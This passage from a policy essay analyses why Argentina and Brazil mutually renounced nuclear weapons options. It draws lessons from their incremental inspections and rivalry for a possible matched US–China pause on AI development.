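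Spektor found no compelling evidence that Brazil had held back because it expected Argentina to do the same. Brazilian leaders did not find Argentine progress alarming enough to require a response. After the 1983 announcement, for example, a Brazilian diplomat studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that the plant had too little power to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

The strongest evidence on the other side came to light in August 1986, when the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported deep shafts at an air force site in the Cachimbo hills, apparently for nuclear tests. Castro Neves recalled that the air force minister had proposed setting off a nuclear explosion on the eve of the return to civilian rule in March 1985, while admitting that Brazil lacked the means to do it. Castro Neves advised against it, and he said President Figueiredo dismissed it as the minister's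 "madness". In 1990 a Brazilian minister revealed that the armed forces had given President Collor a 50-page plan for a weapons programme.

So a few powerful people did want a bomb, or at least an explosion. More importantly, when Brazil explained that the shafts were for nuclear waste, Argentina did not press the matter, although its experts doubted that the site was suitable. Argentina would hardly have let this pass if it had thought Brazil was close to a decisive advantage.

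But neither country could have built a bomb quickly, which may be why both stayed calm. At the Rio meeting, Nicholas Wheeler asked what would have happened if both had been able to make large amounts of bomb-grade uranium by the end of the 1970s. Sebastião do Rego Barros, a former Brazilian ambassador, thought the expense would still have stopped them. Nobody can test this, so the case is weak evidence about how rivals behave when a decisive weapon is within reach.

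### Where relative position did matter

Argentina and Brazil did care about which of them was technically ahead. After Argentina's announcement in 1983, Brazil's nuclear establishment redoubled its work on enrichment. Spektor's finding that Brazilian leaders saw no threat can still be right, because scientists and officers may compete for prestige and budgets while their president is more concerned with problems such as inflation.

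Rubens Ricupero, the envoy who carried Sarney's news to Buenos Aires, thought Brazil's success in 1987 made it easier to agree to a freeze. "It was as if we had tied the game," he said. Roberto Ornstein, who had handled international affairs at Argentina's atomic energy commission, agreed that Brazil found it hard to negotiate while it was behind. Their comments support the view that a follower resists a halt until it has caught up. But Ricupero admitted he had never dealt with the technical side, and the two countries had signed the 1980 accord and the 1985 declaration before Brazil's success. Rough equality probably mattered more for the binding inspections that came later.

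Conditional restraint also explains Argentina's long defence of peaceful explosions. Argentina had no project that needed one, but Carasales thinks it probably wanted to be able to respond in kind if Brazil ever tested a device. The 1991 treaty let both countries drop the option at the same time. Matching each other's restraint therefore helped them make it formal and permanent, but probably did much less to stop them from building bombs.

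The two countries did not always match each other so carefully. Under strong American pressure, Argentina scrapped its Condor II missile in the early 1990s and sent the parts to Spain, which passed them to the United States. Brazil kept its satellite launcher programme, which used much of the same technology. If Argentina had still been guarding its position against Brazil, it would probably have insisted on equal treatment.

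### Civilian rule, debt and friendship

Military rulers settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 accord, so the most popular explanation, the return of elected governments, doesn't fit the dates well. Brazil was still under military rule when it proposed to renounce nuclear explosions in 1984, and Wilson Center's *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response* describes a fluid dialogue on sensitive nuclear questions at the time. But the exchange of visits and the inspections came under civilian governments. Ornstein, a retired naval captain, thought elected governments had the legitimacy to settle lasting questions, which the generals felt they lacked.

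Money had a more direct effect. Both countries had heavy foreign debts and runaway inflation in the 1980s, and nuclear budgets shrank. Finance ministries complained that the programmes used up funds and frightened off foreign investors. Menem and Collor had both won election by promising to bring down inflation, and both had good reason to want Washington's approval.

Foreign pressure in the 1970s pushed enrichment work into secrecy, but it also gave the two rivals a common opponent, and their nuclear officials found that they had similar complaints. In 1977 the American congressman Paul Findley suggested that they inspect each other instead of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil rejected the idea at once, but Argentina was interested and came back to it for years. By 1990 mutual inspection offered both countries a way to satisfy Washington without joining a treaty they had denounced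 for two decades. The rewards were modest, since the new nuclear agreements that Argentina soon signed with the United States, France and Canada did not cover the most sensitive technology.

The wider rivalry was fading too. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war to Britain in 1982, so Brazil was not its most pressing worry. By 1984 Argentina's military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy. The two countries signed a treaty on economic integration in 1988 and founded a common market with Paraguay and Uruguay in 1991. In its summary of John Redick's *Nuclear Illusions*, the Stimson Center attributes the nuclear reversal to domestic political change and to this broader improvement in relations.

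The fading rivalry probably explains the most. It made a lead over the neighbour less valuable, which would lower *p* whoever was in power. Debt raised the cost of a bomb at the same time. The two effects are hard to separate, because a government that needed foreign loans also had good reason to make peace with its neighbour.

### What carries over to the United States and China

Carasales doubted that other countries could copy the model directly. Mallea and colleagues leave open whether its lessons apply where the relationship is one of "enmity and not rivalry". The United States and China are deeply hostile over Taiwan, and each treats the other's AI as a military matter.

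The biggest difference from a matched AI halt is the size of the sacrifice. Argentina and Brazil gave up the option to build weapons that neither could have sold and that would have drained their budgets. The halt would forfeit real benefits, especially if AI's value is mainly absolute. An AI agreement closer to theirs would ban a few dangerous uses and leave the rest alone. But inspectors can measure a uranium sample to see whether it is fit for a reactor or a bomb, while no similar test separates a helpful AI system from a dangerous one.

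Uranium plants are also large, few and slow to change, whereas developers can copy an AI model in minutes and improve it in an ordinary-looking data centre. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, because inspectors can count them. Inspecting 75 facilities in Argentina and Brazil took 98 inspectors, even though neither country was trying to cheat. The United States and China would have far more sites to inspect and much stronger reasons to hide things.

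A bomb built by either country would have threatened the other far more than its builder, so neither government had much reason to fear its own nuclear programme. The case therefore can't show how governments behave when they think their own technology might escape their control. If Washington and Beijing came to believe this about AI, they would have a reason to stop that Argentina and Brazil largely lacked.

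Neither Argentina nor Brazil had to worry about a third contender nearby, since Chile's nuclear programme was much smaller. Britain had the bomb, and after Argentina's defeat in 1982 some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help them control the Falklands, but Argentina still gave up the option. The two leading AI countries are in a similar position for now, since no third country is close behind them, but a permanent halt would give others time to catch up.

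The balance between the rivals is harder to compare across the two cases. Argentina was ahead in nuclear research and Brazil had the stronger industry. The split in AI now looks similar, with the United States ahead in models and computing power and China ahead in industrial robots. But the American lead in computing power is very large, whereas Brazil had caught up with Argentina in enrichment before it accepted inspections.

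Some of the smaller steps would be easy to copy. The two governments told each other about breakthroughs before they told the public, and the communication channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September could carry similar warnings. But while hearing that Argentina had enriched uranium did not help Brazil do the same, a rival warned that an AI system had broken a widely used code would know where to look. A warning could leave out the details and still prevent an alarming surprise.

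The order and pace of events are less encouraging. Argentina and Brazil settled their worst dispute before they began cooperating on nuclear matters, and then took 11 years to get from their first accord to a treaty with inspections. The United States and China have not settled their disputes over Taiwan or chips, and an AI lead of a few months could vanish or grow many times over in 11 years.

Argentina, which was ahead in enrichment, proposed mutual inspections in 1985 and waited five years for Brazil to agree. Spektor calls this "strategic patience", which was possible because Argentina did not much fear what Brazil would do in the meantime. An American government that expects the AI race to be decided within a few years would find it much harder to wait.
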